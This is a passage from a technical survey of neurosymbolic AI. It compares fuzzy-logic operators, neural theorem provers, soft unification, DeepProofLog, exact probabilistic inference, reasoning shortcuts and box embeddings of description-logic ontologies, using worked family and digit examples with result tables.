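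Both ends of that window need correcting. For the family example, Mejri's formula gives about 731,000 as the last safe round. Computing the update round by round shows that it fails earlier, after about 360,000 rounds, when ancestor(Cleo, Cleo) passes 0.5. By then ancestor(Cleo, Bob) has risen to 0.29. Together with the true fact parent(Bob, Cleo), this opens the gate of a rule for ancestor(Cleo, Cleo) about 16 times as wide as at the start. The proof leaves out this effect because it treats a partly true condition as false.

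A rule with six conditions can make the window open one round late, rather than as soon as the number of rounds equals the derivation depth. If all six conditions were derived in the previous round, each has value 0.912 and their sum is 5.47, just below the 5.5 at which the gate is half open. The conclusion then gets only 0.08 and doesn't pass 0.5 until the next round. The tests could not reveal this delay because none of their rules had more than two conditions.

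Neither correction matters much in practice, because a user can run a few extra rounds and stop long before the leak becomes visible. Mejri also describes a gate that is exactly zero for negative inputs. This would remove the upper limit, but the gate's slope vanishes near zero, where training needs a nonzero slope. The t-norm operators have no leak on true-or-false inputs, but they have the flat or vanishing slopes described earlier.

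### Existence is easier than learning

Suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. In Mejri's trials, training ended far from the constructed weights, although the trained operators could still do well on unfamiliar cases. Mejri suggests that these operators spread each rule over many weights, which would make the rules hard to extract.

A trained network's weights would have to be fairly close to the constructed ones for the guarantee to apply. Mejri added random noise to the parameters that mark a rule's conditions, which are +10 or −10 before the sigmoid. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 caused no errors. At 2.5, accuracy on the program with 504 atoms fell to 18%, and at 3, it fell to 1.5%.

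The larger obstacle is size, because the theorem does not cover variables and someone has to write out every instance of every rule. With a thousand people, the family example has two million atoms and about a billion rule instances, and each of LatentGamma's two weight matrices would need some 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. Adding a person requires a new network. Given the list of instances, a symbolic program computes the closure in linear time, so LatentGamma is useful mainly as a component between other trainable parts.

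### SoftReason: learning the operator

*SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) builds such a combination for questions about photographs. Each photograph shows a named person, and answering the question requires following one or more relations in Wikidata, a public collection of facts. For each question, the network considers 20 candidate entities and 100 relations, and it uses the image to estimate a value for each of the 40,000 possible facts.

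It then runs three rounds of a learned immediate-consequence operator. The operator has eight channels, each a soft version of a rule p₁(x, z) ∧ p₂(z, y) → p(x, y). A channel spreads trainable weights over all 100 relations for p₁ and again for p₂. If nearly all the weight falls on "ancestor" for p₁ and "parent" for p₂, the channel works like the second ancestor rule. The question influences which channels count and which relations may receive new facts.

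The weak point is the treatment of the middle person z, the witness. In classical logic, one witness is enough to prove the conclusion. Suppose v_z is the product of the two condition values for witness z. AbdAlmageed multiplies (1 − v_z) over all m candidates, takes the m-th root and subtracts the result from 1. Without the root, this would be the "or" of product logic, in which a single certain witness gives the conclusion a value of 1, but the root turns it into a kind of average.

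For example, suppose the program clips every v_z to between 0.001 and 0.999, because some clipping is needed to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose also that Ann is certainly an ancestor of Bob, Bob is certainly a parent of Cleo, and nobody else is a witness. The value of ancestor(Ann, Cleo) then depends on how many other people are among the candidates.

| Candidates | Value after one round |
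|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.13 |

Irrelevant people thus weaken a valid conclusion, which violates a basic requirement for deductive reasoning. With 20 candidates, the value reaches at most 0.65 after three rounds. Twenty doubtful witnesses with a value of 0.3 each also support a conclusion slightly more than one certain witness does. AbdAlmageed writes that the operator becomes an ordinary Horn rule when the weights concentrate on single relations, but the averaging remains in that case. The lower clipping limit also gives every possible conclusion at least a little support in each round, including conclusions that don't follow from the facts.

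The network can still answer correctly, because it only has to rank the right candidate first. It did so for 94.3% of the test questions, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system in AbdAlmageed's comparison. Accuracy was 93.2% on questions that need one relation and 98.2% on those that need two, and AbdAlmageed takes the result for the longer chains as evidence that the learned closure contributes to deduction. If depth were the main difficulty, accuracy should be lower on the two-relation questions, so they are probably easier for some other reason. They make up only about a fifth of the test, which contains no questions with three relations. AbdAlmageed also does not report how the network performs without the closure step.

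A more basic difficulty is that AbdAlmageed switches off the Wikidata facts at test time, so the network has to take its premises from the photograph and from what it memorised in training. This makes it impossible to change the knowledge base at test time and check whether the answers change accordingly. The experiment measures question answering but does not show whether the operator infers anything.

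### Backward proof with similar symbols

Computing a whole closure is wasteful when the user has one question. To prove ancestor(Ann, Cleo), Prolog searches for a rule whose conclusion matches the goal and finds ancestor(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y) → ancestor(x, y). It sets x to Ann and y to Cleo, which leaves two smaller goals, ancestor(Ann, z) and parent(z, Cleo). It can prove both with z = Bob. The matching step, called unification, can fill in variables but never matches two different names or two different predicates.

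In *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) relaxed that last condition so that a fact about "grandpa" could help answer a question about "grandfather". Their neural theorem prover gives every name and predicate a trainable vector. Variables work as in Prolog, but soft unification lets two different symbols match with score e^(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and a statement gets the score of its best proof. In *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), Rocktäschel explains that multiplying the scores instead would probably make training unstable for long proofs.

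Suppose training has placed "parent" at (1.0, 0.5) and "godparent" at (1.0, 0.7), perhaps because the two relations often hold within the same families. The distance between them is 0.2, so the predicates match with score e^(−0.2) = 0.82. We then add the fact godparent(Dan, Ann) to the family example and ask whether Dan is an ancestor of Ann.

1. The rule parent(x, y) → ancestor(x, y) reduces the question to parent(Dan, Ann).
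2. No such fact exists, but godparent(Dan, Ann) matches it with score 0.82.
3. All other matches are exact, so the proof scores 0.82.

This proof is invalid in classical logic, because the knowledge base has logical models in which Dan has no descendants. The error also spreads. The prover can combine the proof's conclusion with parent(Ann, Bob) to make Dan an ancestor of Bob, and the score stays at 0.82 because that is still the weakest match.

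Names can also match softly. In an example from the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a prover derives child(bob, an) from mother(an, bob). The conclusion is correct, but the proof matches "child" with "mother", "bob" with "an", and "an" with "bob". The false statement child(an, bob) needs only the first match, so it scores at least as high.

A neural theorem prover rarely finds that a statement has no proof. Matching fails only if two statements have different numbers of arguments, or if a proof would use the same rule twice. Rocktäschel and Riedel banned repeated rules to prevent endless loops, but the ban also makes the prover incomplete. For example, proving that a grandparent is an ancestor uses the recursive ancestor rule once, but proving it for a great-grandparent uses the rule twice, so the prover has no valid proof that a great-grandparent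 is an ancestor.

Because almost no match fails, the number of proofs grows very quickly. With 1,000 two-place facts, each of the two conditions in the ancestor rule can match every fact, so a single use of the rule produces a million combinations. Prolog would discard nearly all of them immediately.

Training has a related problem. As *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019) explains, each step changes only two vectors, the worst-matching pair in the highest-scoring proof. If a wrong proof scores highest at the start, training raises its score further and may never reach the right one. Rocktäschel and Riedel got better results when they also trained the vectors with ComplEx, which scores facts directly, without multi-step inference.

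The provers can learn rules as well as vectors. The designer supplies a pattern such as r(x, y) ← s(x, z) ∧ t(z, y), with trainable vectors in place of r, s and t, and after training finds the known predicates whose vectors are nearest. A prover trained on data about countries learned with confidence 0.90 that "located in" is transitive. It also learned, with confidence 0.63, that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour. This second rule is a useful guess, but it is false for neighbours in different regions, so a proof that uses it can reach a false conclusion.

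### Requirements for soft unification

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, list four properties that soft unification should have.

- **Well-defined scores:** logically equivalent programs give every question the same score.
- **No redundancy:** a detour through extra soft matches never raises a proof's score.
- **Connectedness:** for any two symbols, a third can lie between them and be more similar to each than they are to one another.
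- **Trainability:** the score is differentiable, and every proof can receive a gradient.

Neural theorem provers can give the same statement different scores under two logically equivalent programs. If "white", "grey" and "black" lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, neighbours match with score e^(−1) = 0.37 and the extremes with e^(−2) = 0.14. One program states that every colour equals itself. An equivalent program lists the same facts one by one: white equals white, grey equals grey, black equals black. The statement "white equals black" scores 0.14 in the first program but 0.37 in the second, because there both "white" and "black" can match "grey".

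Scoring by the weakest match makes the conflict unavoidable. To keep a detour through grey from scoring higher than the direct match, white and black would have to match at least as well as the weaker of their two matches with grey, but connectedness requires them to match worse than both. Multiplying the scores resolves the conflict, since the detour then scores 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.14, the same as the direct match. In general, if each score is e^(−d) for a true distance d, multiplication never scores a detour higher than the direct match, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

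| System | Well-defined | No redundancy | Connected | Trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousi~Prolog | Yes | Depends on settings | Depends on settings | No |
| WHIRL | No | No | Yes | No |
| Neural theorem prover | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lifted Relational Neural Networks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSoftLog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maene and De Raedt's own system, DeepSoftLog, extends ProbLog, an exact probabilistic logic language, and treats each soft match as an uncertain fact. The godparent proof can then be read as showing that Dan is an ancestor of Ann if "godparent" means the same as "parent", with 0.82 as the probability of that assumption. The inference is valid, and the only uncertainty is in a premise that a user can inspect. Designers can also choose which symbols may match softly and keep the rest exact.

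On the countries data, the systems had to infer a country's region. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

| What the answer depends on | ComplEx | Neural theorem prover | DeepSoftLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's subregion | 99.4 | 90.8 | 100.0 |
| A neighbouring country | 88.0 | 87.4 | 97.7 |
| A neighbour of a neighbour | 48.4 | 56.7 | 97.9 |

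Maene and De Raedt then removed properties from DeepSoftLog and tested it on the middle task. The score fell from 97.7 to 23.7 when they replaced probabilities with minimum and maximum, and to 28.3 when they used a similarity function that rewards detours. Some of the second drop may reflect slower training, since they say this change delays convergence.

Exact probabilities require a lot of computation, however, so DeepSoftLog often keeps only the highest-scoring proofs. Maene and De Raedt acknowledge that this brings back the problem of training the wrong proof.

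### Learning where to search

*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) keeps unification exact and uses the network to guide the search. At each step, symbolic unification determines which rules and facts apply to the current goal. The network computes a vector for the current goal and for each possible next goal, and their dot products determine the probability of each step. A proof's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, and a statement's score is the sum of the probabilities of all its proofs.

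For ancestor(Ann, Cleo), suppose the network chooses the recursive rule with probability 0.9, then the simple rule for ancestor(Ann, z) with probability 0.8. The remaining goals match one fact each. This is the only proof, so the statement scores 0.72. (The calculation leaves out an extra option to give up, which lets the network abandon hopeless searches.)

Every proof that DeepProofLog finds is therefore valid, given the program's rules and facts. The score of 0.72 measures how often the search succeeds, not how certain ancestor(Ann, Cleo) is, since the program entails it. Training widens the gap between the score and entailment. The network earns a reward of +1 for proving a statement labelled true and −1 for proving one labelled false, so it learns to avoid valid proofs of statements labelled false. This is sensible if the rules are only roughly right or the premises come from uncertain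 images. For strict deduction, only whether DeepProofLog found a proof matters, not the score. A failed search is inconclusive unless it covered every possibility.

These rewards turn proof search into a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choices, so Jiao and colleagues can solve it with existing methods. If there are few enough distinct goals, dynamic programming computes each goal's value once and reuses it wherever the goal recurs. In digit-by-digit addition, for example, what remains to be proved can depend only on the position and the carry, so the number of goals grows linearly with the number of digits. If there are too many goals, the network learns from sampled proof attempts instead.

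Jiao and colleagues tested both methods on adding two numbers shown as images of handwritten digits, with only the correct sum as a label. The table gives accuracy and training time.

| Digits per number | Dynamic programming | Sampled proofs | DeepSoftLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0%, 25 min | 93.5%, 26 min | 93.5%, 880 min |
| 15 | 80.8%, 42 min | 76.9%, 50 min | 77.1%, 1,325 min |
| 100 | 37.8%, 106 min | 0%, 283 min | Not finished in 24 hours |
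| 500 | 6.0%, 469 min | 0%, 865 min | Not finished in 24 hours |

Maene and De Raedt themselves report 25.6% for DeepSoftLog at 100 digits, so the last column reflects the time limit and possibly a different set-up. Dynamic programming becomes less accurate on longer numbers because the network misreads some images. Two 100-digit numbers contain 200 images, and 37.8% of sums are right if the network reads each image correctly 99.5% of the time. The zeros for sampled proofs are a failure of search, since random attempts almost never find a rewarded proof in so large a space.

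Knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts about pairs of entities, have too many goals for dynamic programming. Jiao and colleagues therefore used sampling on two of them and started from the scores of RotatE, a method that compares vectors without rules. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first. DeepProofLog raised it from 0.968 to 0.986 on family relations, but only from 0.833 to 0.834 on WN18RR, a set of relations between word meanings. The proofs on WN18RR therefore explain answers that RotatE had mostly found already.

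For the family test set, DeepProofLog still evaluated only 12,334 variable-free instances, while a method that writes out the relevant instances in advance needed 181,095 for proofs of depth 3.

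## Exact inference over uncertain inputs

In fuzzy logic, a network's output of 0.9 means that a statement is true to a high degree. The same output can also be read as the probability that the statement is true. Under this reading, each basic fact is either true or false, the network estimates how likely it is to be true, and classical logic determines which combinations of true and false facts make a conclusion hold.

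### Adding up the cases

Suppose a network reads old family records and gives probability 0.9 to parent(Ann, Bob), 0.8 to parent(Bob, Cleo) and 0.1 to parent(Ann, Cleo). If the three facts are independent, the probability of each combination is a product. The ancestor rules yield ancestor(Ann, Cleo) in five of the eight combinations:

| parent(Ann, Bob) | parent(Bob, Cleo) | parent(Ann, Cleo) | Probability |
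|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.648 |
| true | true | true | 0.072 |
| true | false | true | 0.018 |
| false | true | true | 0.008 |
| false | false | true | 0.002 |

The sum, 0.748, is the probability that Ann is an ancestor of Cleo. This method is called weighted model counting because it adds up the weights of all logical models of a formula.

The result depends only on which combinations of truth values make the formula true, so it obeys all the classical laws that fuzzy connectives break. If p has probability 0.5, "p or not p" gets 0.5 from the case where p is true and 0.5 from the case where it is false, for a total of exactly 1. Equivalent formulas also get equal values. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.5, the product connectives gave three equivalent forms of "if p then q" the values 0.83, 0.80 and 0.70. Each form is false only when p is true and q is false, which has probability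 0.3, so exact counting gives 0.70 every time.

Counting can also test entailment. The test gives every undecided fact probability 0.5 and counts the cases in which the knowledge base is true but the statement is false. The statement follows if and only if the count is 0. From "if A then C" and "if not A then C", the test correctly derives C, which none of the three fuzzy logics could do. Irrelevant facts don't change the count, because their probabilities of being true and false add up to 1.

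The conclusion's value still falls as the chain gets longer. With ten parent links of probability 0.9 each, the conclusion gets 0.35, but this is now the actual probability that all ten links hold.

### DeepProbLog, semantic loss and circuits

DeepProbLog is a logic programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of some facts. Its standard exercise is adding digits shown in images, with only the sum given as a label. Suppose two images have the sum 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 for "zero" and 0.3 for "one", and the second 0.4 and 0.6. Two readings give this sum, (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the label has probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability.

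Semantic loss uses the same count to compute the probability that a constraint holds, then adds the negative logarithm of that probability to an ordinary loss. If a network gives an entity 0.8 for "artist" and 0.5 for "record label", the constraint that no entity is both has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which adds 0.51 to the loss. The constraint applies only during training, so the network can still predict both at test time. DeepProbLog runs its logic program at test time too.

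The gradient also comes from counting. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that the slope for a fact equals the count with that fact true minus the count with it false. For parent(Ann, Bob) this is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72, and for parent(Ann, Cleo) it is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

Each new fact doubles the number of combinations, so listing them all is impractical beyond a few dozen facts. Knowledge compilation instead rewrites the formula as a circuit of sums and products. In the family example, either parent(Ann, Cleo) is true, or it is false and the other two facts are true. The circuit computes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.748. This works because the two alternatives in the sum exclude each other and the factors in each product concern different facts. The program compiles the formula once, and each later evaluation takes time proportional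 to the circuit's size. Sums and products are differentiable, so the training signal can pass through the circuit to the network.

### The price of exactness

Exact counting is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Compilation does not remove this difficulty, because the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. Maene and colleagues show that exact gradients are equally hard to compute. Even approximating them with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard.

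The simplest approximation draws random truth values and checks how often the formula is true. If only one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely assignments makes it true, the program needs about a trillion draws to find that assignment. Sampling can work better as the network becomes more confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, the sampled gradient became a good approximation after about 700 steps. But the larger the formula, the lower the network's error rate on individual facts must be before sampling works, so training on a large problem may never reach that point.

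They also compared approximate gradients with exact ones before training. A similarity of 1 means that both point in the same direction.

| Method | Formulas from a 2021 counting competition | Constraints on road scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only assignments that satisfy the formula | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Product fuzzy logic | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 random assignments | 0.04 | 0.01 |

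Maene and colleagues' method, in the first row, must solve an NP-hard problem to find its samples. On 33 easier formulas, none of the fast methods could reliably raise the formula's probability, although exact solvers handle these formulas easily. The researchers included only formulas that exact solvers can manage, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones, where approximation may be the only option.

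One approximation counts only the most probable proof. This gives a reliable lower bound, which is 0.72 in the family example, where the exact value is 0.748. Product fuzzy logic treats the clauses of a formula as independent even when they share facts. For "(a or b) and (not b or c)", with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25 for a, b and c, it gives 0.509, while the exact value is 0.475. Some solvers keep a lower and an upper bound and narrow the gap until time runs out, so they return a range that is certain to contain the exact value.

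### What independent facts exclude

The examples so far assumed independent facts, as most of these systems do. Suppose the records show that exactly one of Bob and Dan is Cleo's father, but not which. A sensible reasoner would give each man a probability of 0.5. If a network does the same but treats the two facts as independent, it gives a probability of 0.25 to both men being the father and 0.25 to neither, which leaves only 0.5 for exactly one. That last probability reaches 1 only if the network is certain that the father is Bob or certain that he is Dan.

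Training on this constraint therefore pushes the network towards certainty without any evidence about which man it is. The two solutions are also disconnected, because any path between them passes through settings that violate the constraint more. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that such losses bias independent predictions towards overconfidence and that the best solutions to these losses are usually disconnected.

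Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice. A designer could replace the two facts with one variable, "Cleo's father", whose values are Bob and Dan. DeepProbLog programs do this for digits, so no image can be both a 3 and a 5. Dependencies between different images or objects still require a richer probability distribution, and counting then takes more computation.

### Description-logic ontologies as circuits

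In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (January 2026) extended compilation to ontologies written in ALCI, which is ALC plus inverse relations. An ALCI ontology can have infinitely large logical models, so a program cannot write one variable for every object. Instead, they encode descriptions of pairs of objects, following an earlier method by Sebastian Rudolph and colleagues. Each description, called a domino, lists the classes of both objects and the relations between them. An ontology with finitely many names has finitely many dominoes.

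The construction starts with all dominoes that break no axiom by themselves. It then deletes those whose requirements no other domino can meet. For example, a domino is deleted if it describes an object that must have a heart as a part and no remaining domino links such an object to a heart. When no more deletions are possible, the remaining dominoes can be assembled into a logical model of the ontology. The circuit represents the set of remaining dominoes without listing each one.

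In one example, artists and record labels are disjoint classes and only artists can influence each other. Given that Dischord Records is a label, the 14-variable circuit assigns 0 to the claim that Dischord Records influenced The Smiths.

Lazzari and colleagues tested semantic loss and a semantic probabilistic layer as two ways of connecting the circuit to a network. With the semantic probabilistic layer, the network sets the weights inside the circuit, and the layer outputs the circuit's most probable assignment. Inconsistent assignments have probability 0, so the layer never outputs one. It also doesn't assume that the labels are independent.

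The test used a generated ontology with ten disjoint classes and five relations, and four synthetic data sets with different kinds of noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the networks had to identify the classes of two objects and all relations between them.

| Method | All labels right | Consistent with the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6–31% | 1–31% |
| DeepProbLog | 2–5% | 99.8–100% |
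| Semantic loss (weight 0.01) | 6–31% | 98.5–100% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 22–50% | 100% |

The layer was the most accurate and most consistent method, but at least half of its answers contained an error. DeepProbLog's answers were almost always consistent but rarely correct. The plain network's consistency figures are doubtful. The correct labels are consistent by construction, so the share of consistent answers should be at least as high as the share of fully correct ones, but on two data sets it is lower (0.7% against 6.1% on one).

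In a second experiment, the objects' classes were given and the network predicted only the relations. With semantic loss, between 68% and 89% of predictions were consistent, about the same as for the plain network. With the layer, all predictions were still consistent.

The guarantee covers one pair at a time, so the layer could classify Fugazi as an artist in one pair and as a label in another, and each output would be consistent with the ontology. Consistency is also weaker than entailment, since the ontology may neither imply a prediction nor rule it out.

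Size is the main obstacle. The number of clauses grew exponentially with the size of the ontology, and compiling some ontologies with at most 25 classes and 25 relations exceeded a ten-minute limit. Once the circuit was compiled for an ontology with ten classes and five relations, a graphics processor checked large collections of facts almost a thousand times faster than the symbolic reasoners HermiT and Pellet, although these support much richer logics. With fewer than 10,000 individuals, every method took less than a second.

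### Right answers from wrong concepts

An exact inference step can hide errors in the facts it receives. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a network took pairs of handwritten zeros and ones as input. The label was 1 if the digits differed and 0 if they were the same. The program contained this rule, but the network received no labels for single digits.

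| True digits | Label | Digits read with 0 and 1 swapped | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that swaps the digits gives the right answer every time, and each deduction is valid, but it is using a reasoning shortcut. The network learned to predict the labels in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits.

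The labels are consistent with both readings, so a calibrated network would give each reading a probability of 0.5. A network with independent outputs cannot do this and still predict the label, because if each digit has probability 0.5 of being a 1, each possible label also has probability 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues trained another network with one output for each pair of digits, and changed the loss to reward spreading probability over all valid pairs. For two different digits, this network gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each and still predicted the label correctly.

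Faronius and Dos Martires questioned whether the independence assumption causes trouble in typical tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task used to support this objection contained no shortcuts. They concede that a programmer can express any dependence by adding hidden facts to the program, but the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack such facts.

A shortcut becomes dangerous when someone reuses the learned concepts in a different task. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way. If engineers then install the same network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle might not stop for pedestrians.

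### Moose: shortcuts in an ontology

Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026) study this problem for EL++, an extension of EL, with a system called *Moose*. A symbolic reasoner first derives the consequences of the ontology. *Moose* then writes them out for each named individual, so "fives are odd" becomes "image a is not a five, or image a is odd", and compiles the result into a circuit. The network learns to recognise digits from labels such as "a is prime", without seeing any digit labels.

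The experiments included three tasks with digit images. The first used one image with labels for properties such as even or prime, the second used two images of consecutive digits, and the third used two images whose digits differ by two. In the third task, the reasoner had to derive the link between the images by chaining two "successor" relations. The table gives the accuracy for single digits.

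| Method | One image | Consecutive digits | Digits two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ontology | 13% | 9% | 12% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 26% | 15% | 11% |
| DeepProbLog | 42% | 39% | 60% |
| Moose | 48% | 75% | 96% |

No method could do very well on the first task, because 3, 5 and 7 are all odd primes and so have identical labels. Relations to other images remove much of this ambiguity. DeepProbLog and Moose both count exactly, so the gap between them comes mainly from the statements they count over.

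Moose's results also depend on statements that EL++ cannot express: every image shows one of the ten digits, no image shows two, and an image with certain properties must show one of the digits that have them. Without these statements, accuracy on the second and third tasks fell to 17% and 9%, because rules such as "fours are even" do not help the network tell which digit an image shows. Once an image is labeled even, that rule is true whether or not the image shows a four. Some of the reasoning therefore relies on "or", which EL leaves out to keep inference fast.

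Mashkova and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check their main theorems, which establish that a compiled circuit derives the same class statements from a selection of axioms as the symbolic reasoner does. The circuit used in training covers facts about named individuals instead, and it treats "some" as "every". If every mammal has some heart as a part, and Tom is a mammal with a leg, this circuit derives that the leg is a heart. When an axiom names only one kind of part, the circuit also applies it in reverse, so it would classify anything with a heart as a mammal. Neither conclusion follows in EL++. The problem doesn't arise in the digit tasks because each digit has exactly one successor, but it would arise in a medical ontology.

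The experiments used at most two individuals. Compilation took 40 times as long for four individuals as for three.

Moose also allows other kinds of network output. In a test with synthetic pictures of pizzas, the label "not vegetarian" fitted three of the four kinds of pizza equally well. Plain Moose classified 84.5% of the hidden facts correctly, with an average gap of 15.5 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Five networks trained to make different predictions reached 87.9%, with a gap of 12.3 points. A diffusion model, which does not assume independence, reached only 78.5% but reduced the gap to 2.6 points.

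### Two kinds of shortcut, tested in July 2026

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* compares more systems on two tasks. Its own matrix method uses Łukasiewicz connectives, so it does not count exactly.

In the first task, the training data contained no labels for the digit 6. A rule was meant to make up for the missing labels. It stated that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6.

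| Method | Accuracy, all digits | Upside-down sixes not read as 9 | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Matrix method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

DeepProbLog and semantic loss satisfied the rule by no longer recognising upside-down sixes as nines. Exact counting does not prevent this. For independent facts, the exact probability of "if a then c" equals the Reichenbach implication, which training can also raise by lowering the probability of a.

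The paper attributes the matrix method's success to the direct link between each network output and one logical fact. But NeurASP has a similar link and recognised no sixes, while DeepStochLog, which relies on stochastic grammars, recognised the most. The paper concludes that how a system is optimised also matters. On a second collection of digits, the matrix method recognised only 42.4% of the sixes.

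In the second task, MNIST-Half, the systems learned from only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how a network must classify 0 and 1. The other two allow three ways of classifying 2, 3 and 4, including one that labels 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. A network that does this gets all four sums right but correctly classifies only the zeros and ones, which make up about 41% of the test images. NeurASP and the matrix method both scored 41.1%.

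DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, and semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1%. The paper counts these results as shortcuts too, but any network that had learned the four sums would have scored about 41% or more. These systems had failed to learn the task, so their scores don't show how they handle shortcuts.

Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. NeurASP then rose to 97.4%, but the matrix method rose only to 68.3% and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. Removing the ambiguity was necessary but not enough, because the method still had to find the one remaining solution.

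Exact inference guarantees that a conclusion has the right probability given the rules and the probabilities of the facts, but it doesn't detect when a network has learned to read the digit 2 as "three". A designer can check for this problem before training by working out which other readings of the concepts would produce the same labels. Van Krieken and colleagues consider direct labels for the concepts the most reliable remedy, though expensive. In MNIST-Half, a few labelled images of the digit 2 would be enough to rule out the wrong readings, because fixing the meaning of 2 also fixes the meanings of 3 and 4.

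## Description-logic concepts as regions in space

Lazzari and colleagues' circuits became too large for some ontologies with only 25 classes. An approach that needs less computation represents each class as a region of space and each individual as a point, and places each subclass inside its superclass. If the region for cats lies inside the region for mammals, and the region for mammals lies inside the region for animals, then the region for cats lies inside the region for animals, so no program has to apply a rule to infer that cats are animals. *Ontology Embedding* (Chen, Mashkova and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 80 papers on turning ontologies into vectors or regions, about 40 of which introduce new methods.

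An early method, ELEm, represented each class as a ball and each relation as a fixed shift. Most later methods for EL use boxes, which consist of one interval per coordinate.

### The Cat example in boxes

These methods first rewrite an EL ontology so that every axiom has one of four normal forms, then give each form a loss. Jackermeier, Chen and Horrocks (2023), in *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++*, build all their losses from one measure of how far box A sticks out of box B. In each coordinate, it is

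max(0, |c(A) − c(B)| + o(A) − o(B) − γ),

where c is the centre of a box, o is half its width and γ is a tolerance called the margin. Suppose γ is 0, Cat is [3, 5] and Mammal is [0, 4]. The loss is |4 − 2| + 1 − 2 = 1, because Cat sticks out by 1. Training then moves and resizes both boxes until Cat fits.

*TransBox* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2024) represents a relation as a box of permitted differences, so x has y as a part if x − y lies in the box for hasPart. The class ∃hasPart.Heart is then also a box, whose lower and upper corners are the sums of the corresponding corners of Heart and hasPart. All four losses then measure whether one box lies inside another.

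The Cat example lacks an axiom with "and", so we add one stating that pet cats are vaccinated. One coordinate is enough for the following placement:

- Cat [1, 2], Mammal [0, 4], HeartedAnimal [−2, 6]
- Pet [1.5, 8], VaccinatedAnimal [1.5, 3]
- Heart [10, 11], hasPart [−11, −6], and therefore ∃hasPart.Heart [−1, 5]

| Normal form | Axiom | Containment that makes the loss zero |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊑ B | Cat ⊑ Mammal | [1, 2] in [0, 4] |
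| A ⊓ B ⊑ C | Cat ⊓ Pet ⊑ VaccinatedAnimal | [1.5, 2] in [1.5, 3] |
| A ⊑ ∃r.B | Mammal ⊑ ∃hasPart.Heart | [0, 4] in [−1, 5] |
| ∃r.B ⊑ A | ∃hasPart.Heart ⊑ HeartedAnimal | [−1, 5] in [−2, 6] |

The sign ⊓ means "and", so Cat ⊓ Pet is the overlap of the two boxes. To find out whether cats are animals with hearts, a program only has to check whether [1, 2] lies inside [−2, 6]. Individual hearts don't need names, as they would in Logic Tensor Networks whose quantifiers range over listed objects. For example, a mammal at 0 has the point 10 as its heart because 0 − 10 is a permitted difference.

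### What zero loss guarantees

The usual theorem for these methods is that an embedding with zero loss is a logical model of the ontology, with the points of the space as its objects. Every statement the ontology entails therefore holds in the geometry, so zero loss gives perfect recall. Jackermeier and colleagues prove this theorem for their own box embeddings.

It does not give perfect precision, because the geometry can also make statements true that the axioms do not imply, as in the taxonomy experiments with Logic Tensor Networks. In the placement above, VaccinatedAnimal lies inside both Mammal and Pet, so every vaccinated animal is a pet mammal. This does not follow from the axioms, and it is false in reality because farmers vaccinate chickens, which are not mammals.

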